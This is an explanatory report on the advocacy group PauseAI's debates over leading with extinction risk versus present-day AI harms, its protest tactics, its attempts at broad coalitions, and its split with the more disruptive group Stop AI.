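# PauseAI's messaging debates: extinction framing, protest tactics and broad coalitions

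## What PauseAI is and why it began with extinction

PauseAI is an international federation of mostly volunteer groups that campaigns to halt the training of more capable frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in May 2023. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and leads, is a legally separate organisation with a very similar demand. Both came out of AI safety, a field whose members worry mainly that people will lose control of very capable AI systems. Most leaders of the two groups think this could cause human extinction, a danger they usually call "existential risk" or "x-risk".

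Many people dislike AI for other reasons, especially present-day harms, which are those AI already causes or soon may, such as lost work, copied art, deepfakes and surveillance. Both groups need large numbers of supporters, so they have had to decide how much to rely on extinction framing, which presents AI mainly as a threat to humanity's survival, and how much to campaign on the concerns people already have.

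### Two founders, two organisations

Before PauseAI, Meindertsma worked as a database engineer, ran the software firm Ontola.io and co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve citizens in decisions. According to the Clearer Thinking podcast, he had read about AI safety for several years before he decided to spend most of his time on preventing an AI catastrophe. PauseAI began as an online chat server on Discord. Members held weekly calls, and individual volunteers started groups in their own countries by handing out flyers or writing to politicians, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising appeal by da Rui and Fournes. PauseAI notes on its donation page that it has been a registered non-profit foundation since February 2024.

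Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked at a think tank. She learned about AI risk through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Much of the AI safety field grew out of that movement, though she has since broken with it. In an interview from early 2024, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she explained why she had turned to campaigning. For about ten years AI safety people had preferred an inside game, seeking change from within companies and governments, because they assumed that the public would not understand the danger and that politicians would think them crazy. Then in spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause, and polls showed wide support for regulating AI. Elmore concluded that an outside game, public pressure on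 companies and governments, had become possible. Her colleagues were less keen than she had expected, so she began campaigning herself.

The two organisations have separate leaders and funding, but outsiders do not always distinguish between them. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes' appeal argued that whatever either group does, good or bad, will reflect on the other, and that only a new name would change this. Another thought PauseAI owed donors a fuller account of how closely the two had worked together early on. The separation has some practical importance because American companies build much of the world's frontier AI and PauseAI's federation has no American chapter. A would-be donor gave the lack of an American chapter as the main reason for holding back, guessing that a treaty was about three times as likely to come from pressure on American policymakers as from pressure on Australian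 ones. The donor admitted having no evidence for the number. If the guess is even roughly right, the separate American organisation writes the PauseAI messaging that matters most.

### What they demand

PauseAI asks governments to sign an international treaty that pauses the training of "the most powerful general AI systems" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The proposed pause has no end date. PauseAI's statement used to call it "temporary", but the group dropped the word in September 2025 because some readers took it as a forecast that the safety problem would be solved quickly.

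Elmore's definition is similar. She told The Inside View that she wanted an indefinite global pause on training runs that use significantly more resources than those behind current systems, ideally under a treaty the United Nations would help broker. She said she would stop campaigning if somebody solved AI safety. If a fifty-year pause brought no progress, she thought the case for giving up the technology altogether would be clearer.

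Some people who share her fears favour a "surgical" pause, timed for when it would do the most good. They argue that safety researchers learn from each new generation of models, so pausing too early wastes some of that learning. Elmore granted that there might be something to learn but did not think this amounted to a policy. She argued that nobody knows at what point AI becomes too dangerous, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. She added that governments are slow, so campaigners have to ask for a pause well before it is needed. The second point seems stronger, since it holds even if researchers get better at spotting dangerous capabilities.

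Da Rui and Fournes see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe. They say they would back a better one if it appeared, but that a movement cannot rally behind a hedged portfolio of policies and "needs one clear, defensible demand". The demand, as PauseAI words it, does not mention extinction, so an illustrator or a union official could sign it without believing that AI will kill anybody. The groups have mostly had to argue about which reasons to give for it, and to whom.

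### The case for leading with extinction

The simplest reason PauseAI began with extinction is that Meindertsma believes AI could cause it. He also had grounds in 2023 for thinking that the claim had become respectable, because campaigners could point to people whom journalists and ministers already took seriously. In an article arguing for a pause, he and Otto Barten, director of a Dutch nonprofit called the Existential Risk Observatory, pointed out that hundreds of scientists and industry leaders had just ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General had echoed the warning, as had the British prime minister, who was putting £100 million into AI safety research.

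The risk of extinction also supports PauseAI's demand for a global pause better than most other complaints about AI do. Licensing rules might settle a dispute over copied art, and a government can address some job losses through taxes or retraining. Neither problem obviously requires every country to stop training larger models, but a system that nobody can control and that might kill people everywhere comes much closer to requiring it.

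PauseAI's *Theory of Change* warns volunteers that the scenario is so extreme that a listener's gut response is to dismiss it as "crazy talk". It therefore advises them to cite expert surveys and the three most cited AI scientists, all of whom have warned of the danger. It also advises them to avoid jargon, let their own fear and anger show, and stress uncertainty instead of predicting that AI will take over. This is sensible advice for dealing with disbelief, but it helps less with listeners who find the warning plausible but are more worried about paying next year's rent.

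Other listeners suspect that companies talk up the end of the world to make their products sound powerful. PauseAI answers on its website with a chronology. Writers and researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, who had no AI product to sell, were warning of extinction long before 2023, while the companies hardly mentioned it until that year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did write about the risk on a private blog in 2015, before founding the company. But when the post came up at a Senate hearing in May 2023, he answered by talking about jobs and the economy. The chronology is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't rule out that they benefit from it now, and the suspicion has lasted. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, was still answering it in September 2026, when *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quoted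 him as saying it was "totally understandable" that people might suspect a marketing stunt.

### The first protests, and the work nobody saw

PauseAI announced its first protest on 5 May 2023, four days after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. PauseAI says the protest took place "right at OpenAI's doorstep". A handful of its members came. The group's sole purpose was, and still is, a global pause on the development of frontier models. The British group held its first protest the same year, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Miller told Foot that the only people there were Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart.

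Elmore held two protests in San Francisco later in 2023, each with a narrower demand. About 25 people gathered at Meta's building to ask the company to stop open-sourcing its large language models. Open-sourcing a model in this sense means publishing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the company cannot take them back. The second protest, in a park, was one of seven around the world before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The protesters wanted the summit to stay focused on safety. Elmore told The Inside View that the summit's messaging had wavered between coordination on safety and assurances that nobody wished to hold industry back.

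The Meta protest drew far more press than Elmore had expected, and the summit protest drew less. She was unsure why. The first was a novelty, but she also suspected that a protest outside a company's door makes an easier story than one in a park about a meeting in another country. Partly for that reason, she chose OpenAI as her next target. Two events are too few to prove much. The Meta protest also bears on the later disputes, because many of the reporters who came already had complaints about Meta and asked Elmore how her protest against dangerous models fitted in with them.

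Protests gave both groups their public image, but Meindertsma has said that they were a small part of PauseAI's work and that most of its results came from volunteers lobbying out of public view. He spent far more of his own time writing to and meeting politicians and journalists than on protests, and he built a tool that helps volunteers write to their representatives. He thinks the two activities help each other, because protests bring in recruits who then lobby, and a recognisable name makes it easier to get a meeting. PauseAI US also lists a grassroots movement and direct lobbying as its main fronts.

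The results are hard to credit to any one group. PauseAI says its volunteers "and others" contacted American senators about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then struck out by 99 votes to 1. That margin makes it unlikely that any one group's letters made the difference. PauseAI's role is clearer in an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, which it organised and 60 British politicians signed.

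### New leadership and little money

For its first two years PauseAI ran almost entirely on volunteers. In 2025 a grant from the Future of Life Institute let it advertise four paid posts. That December, Maxime Fournes became chief executive and Meindertsma moved to the board. Fournes had worked in deep learning for about a decade, then spent two unpaid years building PauseAI France. A small paid team replaced a leadership group of around twenty people, whose attendance varied from meeting to meeting.

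The change gave PauseAI Global, the federation's central team, more say over the message. National chapters now adopt a common charter, common public positions and shared messaging guidance. They may add to these but not contradict them, and the central team can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. Important press requests go to a communications director. da Rui and Fournes present these measures as protection against drift, the risk that new members could pull a fast-growing movement away from its purpose.

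They put PauseAI's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, across more than fifteen countries. Another $300,000 a year would keep the central team running, about $1 million would pay for its growth plan, and $3.5 million would add paid campaigns and more organisers. For comparison, Fournes noted in the comments that the Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024 alone. PauseAI US is also small, with three employees in mid-2026, including Elmore. An earlier fundraiser raised $100,000, which PauseAI US described as "more than a third of 2025 in runway", so its budget for that year was presumably below $300,000.

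PauseAI's money was due to run out in October 2026, but its British group was still active after that date. On 21 November about 1,000 people marched with the group from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to call for a treaty and binding rules, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. A march in London in February had drawn about 300. The November march doesn't show whether the central team found new funds, because chapters can carry on for some time without the central team, and PauseAI France already pays its own staff. Four days after the march, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and wrote that they could use more money within weeks.

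### The choice of message

A group this poor cannot buy attention, so it needs a message that moves people to turn up. Some evidence suggests that extinction is a bad place to start. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Seismic has no obvious motive to play the danger down. But people can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about their jobs.

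The alternative is to begin with those worries and look for allies among artists, unions, and AI ethics researchers and campaigners, who focus on present-day harms and corporate power. Recruits might later come to worry about extinction, or they might stay for their own reasons and want something other than a treaty. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes' appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The Australian group handles this by keeping its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction, and by steering the conversation back to it when someone brings up data centres.

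The extinction message had its most successful fortnight so far in September 2026. After news stories about AI agents hacking companies, and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, Foot reported. "Suddenly the message clicks," said Miller, who had been giving the same warning since 2023. The sign-ups are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction simply puts people off. But the hacking stories and the extinction warnings arrived together, so nobody can say how many people joined because they feared extinction and how many because of the hacking.

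## Seeking allies among artists, workers and AI ethics groups

Elmore has described PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier AI "for whatever reason they may have". Its members include artists angry about copyright, climate activists, and actors from the union SAG-AFTRA who want control over digital copies of themselves. Elmore fears extinction most, but she also worries about the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. She argues that a pause would help with all these problems because it would stop companies from building more powerful models before anybody knows what they are doing. On this view, AI ethics groups and people who fear extinction have no reason to feud.

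The argument is strongest for harms that grow as models become more powerful, as job losses probably do. It is weaker for artists, because existing image generators can imitate an illustrator's style and would still do so during a pause on training larger models. An illustrator might reasonably prefer a law that makes companies pay for the work they train on.

### Objections to a broad coalition

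Some people who worry about extinction think such a law could do harm. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, an essay written when digital artists were protesting against AI images on ArtStation, warned that bad AI rules may be hard to undo. Arbitrary limits on training data might deprive safety researchers of data they need, and that harm could outweigh the benefit of slowing AI down. A later critic of PauseAI argued on an effective altruism forum that opponents of AI want very different things, so a coalition could end up fighting image generators, which have little to do with extinction. The coalition might also win rules that strengthen the largest companies and discourage independent researchers.

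PauseAI's single demand partly addresses this. An artist who supports a treaty on frontier training has not committed PauseAI to a copyright law. But the group can't control what its allies ask for once politicians start to listen. In the comments on PauseAI's 2026 funding appeal, one reader passed on a worry that people who build mass political support often lose it to more skilled operators. The reader cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency meant to protect the public from railway companies, which the railways may have ended up using against their competitors. AI companies could likewise set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a say in which research is allowed, and continue their own work while it blocked everyone else's.

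PauseAI replied that a clear demand, careful policy drafting and alert members would make this harder. These precautions are sensible, but they protect PauseAI's own membership better than they protect a loose alliance whose other members answer to someone else.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, instead questions some campaigners' honesty. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. He accepts that job losses, AI in warfare and harm to children deserve serious attention, but he thinks one-sided campaigning has led people to overestimate some problems, such as the environmental damage from data centres. He asks whether a group holds a consistent position or just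 promotes whatever will sway the public at the time.

Elmore does fairly well by that standard, since she says openly that extinction is her main fear and that other members have other reasons. One supporter suggested that PauseAI's leaders should approach artists the same way, by saying that they care mostly about extinction but would like to ally with people who have lost work to AI. A campaigner who talked only about copyright, hoping to change the listener's mind later, would do worse, and PauseAI Global came closer to that when it tried to recruit artists.

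### The artists who did not join

A PauseAI Global organiser described the attempt to build a broad coalition in an online discussion. The organiser had expected that people who backed a pause for any reason would eventually come to worry about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. Starting with other concerns seemed more efficient than opening with extinction, because more people would listen.

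The organiser got the administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. A few media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. After thinking it over for about a year, the organiser concluded that PauseAI should put the threat of extinction "front-and-centre" in everything it does, and that even a successful copyright campaign would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction.

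The failure is weak evidence about artists in general. The organiser said they did not know why it happened, and a shared post in a large Facebook group is easy to scroll past. PauseAI did not try an extinction message on the same people, so there is nothing to compare the result with. Some artists may also have thought a pause would do little for them. The worry about direction is more persuasive and doesn't depend on the numbers, because someone who joins over copyright may well leave when the copyright dispute ends.

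The organiser cited a 2025 protest against Google DeepMind as an example of the newer approach. The company had signed voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety at an international summit in Seoul. PauseAI accused it of breaking them because it had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. The organiser doubted that humanity's survival depended on this promise, but the breach was topical and, in the organiser's view, indisputable. The placards, the speeches and a comic sketch all presented extinction as a major reason to care about the breach.

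In August 2025 PauseAI UK followed the protest with its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A couple of months later the company gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK has drawn attention to the timing. The letter may have helped, but so may the embarrassing coverage in *TIME*, and the company could have had its own reasons. Several of the MPs who signed the letter also spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed, while the copyright campaigns produced nothing comparable.

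### PauseAI UK's written policy

PauseAI UK set out its messaging policy in a fundraising post in 2026. It presents itself as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI, and leaves the harms of current systems to others. It expects this to help it grow faster than groups that focus on current harms, because every advance in AI will worry more people and lead them to look for an organisation like PauseAI. The policy is to use a measured tone, positive imagery and politically neutral language, so that people who have never protested feel welcome.

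Within those limits, the group talks about more than extinction. It expects many people to respond more strongly to job automation or autonomous weapons, because these dangers are easier to picture and have begun to appear. The policy treats them as serious in their own right and as "a good stepping stone" towards thinking about extinction. The wording of a 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", also starts with work and hints at something worse.

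This differs from the similar theory that the PauseAI Global organiser had given up, because copyright disputes concern models that companies have already trained, while mass automation would probably require more capable ones. A worker who fears automation therefore has a direct reason to want a pause, even if they are never convinced by the extinction argument. The policy also admits that campaigners have strong short-term incentives to water down their demands. PauseAI UK relies on its name as a safeguard, since the name contains the demand.

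### The London march of February 2026

PauseAI UK tried a formal alliance on 28 February 2026. Its main partner was Pull the Plug, a British group that concentrates on the harms of current AI. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set it up at the end of 2025. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would deliberate and decide how companies may develop AI.

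The marchers walked from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report in the AI politics publication Transformer, put peak attendance at about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. A volunteer wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), but this is almost certainly wrong, because PauseAI (2026) had every reason to publish a high figure and claimed only "more than 300". PauseAI UK said the two groups turned out in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 people came with PauseAI.

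The speakers raised a wide range of concerns. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and argued that states could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear arms. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time. In the crowd, Transformer found three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Many others mentioned data centres and their water use.

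Artists did turn up about a year after the Facebook post failed, for an event whose co-host took up their complaint directly. They may be easier to reach through an ally who shares their grievance than through an organisation that hopes to replace it with another.

Accounts differ on how much the marchers heard about extinction. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk while other speakers chose other subjects. One unsympathetic marcher, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, complained of "doomer" talk from speakers and organisers, which the marcher thought the worst possible basis for a popular front. PauseAI's press release on the day quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10 and 50 per cent. However, a commenter on the later funding appeal praised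 the Australian chapter for focusing on extinction, which the commenter called "quite different" from what PauseAI did in Britain. The two eyewitness accounts, one of them hostile, are better evidence about the march than this remark about the British group in general, though someone who heard only Kent's speech might not have heard extinction mentioned.

The marchers may not have agreed on a remedy. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told them, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." The press release went further, saying they had marched to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. But a musician named Andy told Transformer that he would license legitimate uses of AI and forbid the rest. Pull the Plug wanted the decision left to citizens' assemblies, which might reject a pause. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer wrote that "we were asking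 for a pause", but she meant one long enough for people to decide together what to build, whereas PauseAI's proposed pause has no end date. "Slow down" seems a fair summary of the crowd's mood, but the demand in the press release seems to have been mainly PauseAI's.

The same volunteer recorded a conversation with a passer-by who asked about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare and surveillance but decided these were hard to explain to a stranger, so she talked about data centres. He turned out to be a lawyer worried about his own job, because AI sometimes drafted documents better than he did.

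At the day's closing assembly, people discussed their fears and hopes in small groups, and the organisers welcomed disagreement. This was a good way to keep the peace between campaigners who had long distrusted each other. But they did not have to agree on a policy, and critics of broad coalitions expect conflict to start when members must do so.

### Separate marches by the end of the year

A broad coalition still had influential supporters after the February march. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that protests about future superintelligence "can only rally so many people", especially when they make hedged demands of company bosses. It recommended a coalition that could turn wider anxiety and anger about AI into political action.

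Such coalitions formed, but PauseAI does not seem to have had a leading part in them. On 20 October 2026 the American campaign Irreplaceable held a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Its page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partners, including the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United. A later version of the page added four more, among them New York Communities for Change. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US appeared on either list, although their members may have joined in. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters, and that protesters nationwide wanted congressional regulation of AI and a freeze on its rapid development.

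The walkout suggests that a broad coalition doesn't have to play down extinction. Irreplaceable filled much of its page with warnings from people at AI companies, including an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. It then turned to stolen work, lost jobs, the climate and surveillance. Nurses and climate campaigners endorsed the page. They may have found this easier because the warnings came from inside the industry and September's news had made those warnings familiar.

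Pull the Plug held its next big march in London on 5 December, organised jointly with Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited anyone concerned about AI and listed misinformation, surveillance, copied work, environmental damage and harm to marginalised groups, but did not mention extinction. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose to walk with a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. PauseAI UK, which has a policy of strict political neutrality, might have been uncomfortable with that.

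Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported that hundreds marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street in December, and mentioned PauseAI only for its own rally two weeks earlier, on 21 November. The two groups had marched together in February. Joint organising appears to have lapsed since then, though there is no sign of a quarrel and PauseAI members could have attended the December march.

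PauseAI's November rally drew about 1,000 people, apparently more than the broader march in December. That fits PauseAI UK's prediction that a focus on future AI would help it grow faster. But two events aren't enough to establish that the message made the difference, since the weather, budgets and publicity may also have differed.

### Research on framing

AI ethics groups have often objected that talk of extinction distracts people from current harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout.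 This should reassure ethics groups that are wary of marching with PauseAI, though a minister or newspaper editor with limited time might still neglect one problem for the other. The experiments also measured concern just after people read the headlines, not whether they would join a campaign.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to studying recruitment. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This format keeps people from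 giving every message a high score.

Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least across wordings. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This is the best evidence against leading with extinction, but it has limits. The method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message could still persuade many people. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, so the two fears may be about equally common. Wording also mattered, as one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The test came almost a year before the warnings and hacking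 incidents of September 2026, which could have changed the ranking.

Other findings point the same way. Ng cites a large study by a British group, which he does not name, that found extinction messages had largely failed while messages about warfare and the environment worked better. Transformer saw research from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. These findings are harder to weigh because neither account gives a sample size or the wording of the messages. The weapons result suits PauseAI better than most, because Tavera could talk about autonomous weapons in London without straying far from her group's main concern.

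Starting with jobs has a further problem. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message that does well in a survey may therefore not lead people to political action. The survey also didn't test whether people who were moved by jobs would support a halt to frontier training. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. The PauseAI Global organiser once believed something similar about artists, but none of these studies followed people for long enough to find out whether it happens. PauseAI could learn more by asking new members why they joined, and asking them again a year later.

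## How far protest should go and what it should demand

### The protest over OpenAI's military work

In February 2024 Elmore led a protest at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. She had planned it about six weeks ahead as a general protest against the company, but then OpenAI dropped a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and news of a contract with the Pentagon followed. Elmore made reversing this the protest's "small ask", her name for a topical demand that gives reporters a reason to come. The "big ask" is always a pause, which she assumes is the only demand most onlookers will notice.

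Elmore made a bad mistake in the press release. She quoted OpenAI's charter, which sets out the company's guiding principles, then kept writing "charter" where she meant the usage policy. As a result, she accused OpenAI of betraying its principles when it had changed its terms for customers. Volunteer proofreaders missed the mistake, and Elmore repeated it aloud until she half believed it. Once she noticed, she spent hours tracking down copies, added notes to the corrected ones, and told the protesters in their group chat that the true story was a lot less serious, but she couldn't reach people who had only seen a flyer.

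Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who attended, sent Elmore a draft criticism the same night. By her account, he called the protest deceptive and said she should have done more to correct the error or dropped the military demand. He also wanted the effective altruism community to have a way to prevent "unilateral action" of this kind. Elmore told him he could publish the draft, but said PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need the movement's approval.

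Elmore's efforts to correct the record make deliberate deception unlikely. But Samin had a point that anyone who decided to come because they thought OpenAI had broken its charter deserved to be told beforehand that it hadn't. In response, Elmore decided that her first employee would check all future publicity.

The small demand was also weak because OpenAI could have restored the ban the next day and gone on training larger models, so a victory would have brought a pause no closer. PauseAI chose a better demand in 2025, when it protested over Google DeepMind's broken promise on safety testing. Someone who fears extinction has reason to want that promise kept, even if keeping it would fall far short of a pause.

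### The split with Stop AI

When PauseAI held protests in several countries in May 2024, WIRED reported that participants were split over how disruptive they should be. Elmore has since written that she "kicked the founders out of PauseAI", meaning the people who went on to set up Stop AI, because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts. She also complained that they had more or less stolen the name. This is only her account, but people do confuse the two groups. In late 2025, somebody criticised PauseAI online because protesters had reportedly interrupted a talk by the head of an effective altruist organisation, then learned from a friend that the protesters were from Stop AI.

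In October 2024 Stop AI announced that its members would sit down to block OpenAI's entrance gate, accept arrest, and return after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have tried this defence with mixed results. If the defence succeeded, Stop AI hoped to be free to keep blocking AI offices and data centres.

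The announcement stated that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI this way. In a commentary, one of Stop AI's own organisers expected a blockade to annoy OpenAI and draw public attention, but thought that stopping AI would take many communities working to restrict its data, hardware and uses.

Stop AI also put the probability that such AI would cause human extinction above 99 per cent, on the grounds that nobody can prove it safe. That doesn't follow, because failing to prove something safe doesn't show that it will kill everyone. The organiser admitted that the announcement contained "a reasoning leap" and supplied a longer argument, which starts from the premise that machines need different physical conditions from living bodies. The organiser argued that, over time, the components best at preserving and copying themselves will spread and change the environment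 to suit their needs. No control system can catch every harmful effect, on this view, so sooner or later one will be fatal.

This argument depends heavily on the phrase "sooner or later". A constant risk of 1 per cent a year also passes 99 per cent cumulatively, but that takes about 460 years. The announcement gave no such time span and warned that human-level AI might arrive within the year, so most readers would have taken the figure as a forecast for their own lifetimes. One reader objected that only a fringe minority believed it, even among people worried about AI, and that the public would dismiss the group as cranks. Another replied that Extinction Rebellion had also gone beyond the scientific evidence and still succeeded. That may be true, but a large body of climate science supported Extinction Rebellion's less extreme claims.

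PauseAI advises volunteers to stress uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 99 per cent. Miller set a better example in a September 2026 interview with Foot, where he sounded alarmed without claiming to know the future. He thought a 10 per cent chance of extinction "somewhat optimistic" if nobody paused, but said he did not expect humanity to die out, because people would realise the danger and stop.

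The difference between the two estimates helps explain why the demands differ. If extinction is almost certain however carefully anyone builds the technology, more safety research won't help, and the only sensible demand is a permanent end to development. PauseAI leaves open the possibility that people will learn to build it safely. In court, though, Stop AI planned to rely heavily on present-day harms such as disinformation and deepfakes, because a necessity defence requires an emergency that has already begun.

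### Why PauseAI wants its protests to look ordinary

Da Rui and Fournes make PauseAI's fullest case for lawful protest in their 2026 appeal. They borrow a scheme from the American social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who argued that lasting movements need people in four roles and tend to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. In AI safety, this role includes the scientists and science communicators who inform everyone else. Reformers work inside institutions, drafting policy and briefing politicians. Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance. Change agents organise ordinary citizens and try to win over the majority.

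Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI a change agent, though most people would class it with the rebels because it holds protests. They use protests to show politicians how many voters care and how seriously, so they think the marchers should look like a fair sample of the electorate, a style they call "mainstream-coded". They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. A march of respectable constituents might have made the cause politically safer for her to support, while a blockade could have made it more embarrassing. They also worry that parts of the industry are trying to portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants, and they don't want to make that easier.

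If Moyer is right, AI safety also needs rebels, so the scheme doesn't show that civil disobedience is a mistake. Da Rui and Fournes accept this when they list "radical activists" among the groups whose work complements their own. But they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence or use tactics that would damage PauseAI's longer-term aims. That division of labour seems reasonable, provided the public can tell the groups apart, which is harder when two of them have names as similar as PauseAI and Stop AI.

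Da Rui and Fournes also blur the distinction between illegal and violent protest by listing "violent or illegal factions" as a single way the movement could fail. Stop AI's planned sit-in was illegal, but its organiser insisted that it would be peaceful and said the group refused to work with activists who had other plans. PauseAI can have good reasons to avoid both sit-ins and violence without treating them as the same danger.

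PauseAI will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence and will not ally with them. The group thinks the damage from such an association can be repaired if it acts quickly, but would be "catastrophic" otherwise. Leaders are also supposed to keep making the moral and strategic case for non-violence, so that members come to believe it themselves.

News reports in spring 2026 linked a violent attack to a man who had posted in PauseAI's public Discord server. The rule is harder to apply to someone like him than to an organised faction, because he was not an ally PauseAI could turn away, and anyone can join the server. Arguing for non-violence there might reach a few such people. Otherwise PauseAI can only condemn an attack after it happens. A closed server would be safer, but PauseAI has recruited many of its volunteers through the open one.

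### A treaty, a permanent end or a conditional promise

Stop the AI Race, a separate campaign that has marched in San Francisco, makes a narrower demand than PauseAI or Stop AI. It wants the head of every major AI company to publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major company in the world credibly does the same.

The wording persuaded at least one person to march. Robin Sloan, a novelist who has been thinking about this technology for ten years, described in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) how he walked from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's in July with a marching band and a crowd he called "goofy and polite". He wrote that he would have stayed away from a march about "the diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'", but this one had an objective that somebody could conceivably meet, which he considered rare in a protest movement.

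Sloan does not want to outlaw language models, and he is unsure that the danger is as great as "the doomiest doomers imagine". He thinks companies are changing the economy and human psychology with systems nobody really understands, and that society should take years over such changes instead of weeks. Because everyone at the march was making the same precise demand, he could join people who fear extinction without sharing their estimate of the risk, which is roughly what a broad coalition is supposed to allow. He is only one marcher, though, and as a writer he may care more than most people about how a demand is phrased.

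Sloan also noticed that one company had come close to agreeing. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, had written that it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. It expected Anthropic to stop if there were systems for checking that other leading developers had stopped too. Sloan thought the statement had "a few extra clauses" but shared the spirit of the demand.

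A promise to pause if everybody else does requires very little of a company while even one competitor refuses, and companies could argue for years over what counts as a credible pause. But the promise has some value before anyone stops. Executives often defend the AI race by saying that their rivals would carry on without them. If all the major companies had publicly promised to stop together, that excuse would be much weaker, and governments could concentrate on verification.

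Da Rui and Fournes distinguish between leaders who stay in the race because they think it is inevitable and those reckless enough to gamble with everyone's lives. A conditional promise might persuade the first group to stop, but it gives the reckless leaders no reason to, and a single reckless company would release all the others from their promises. PauseAI's treaty is meant to bind reckless companies and governments as well, but it is much harder to get because several powerful states would have to sign and enforce it.

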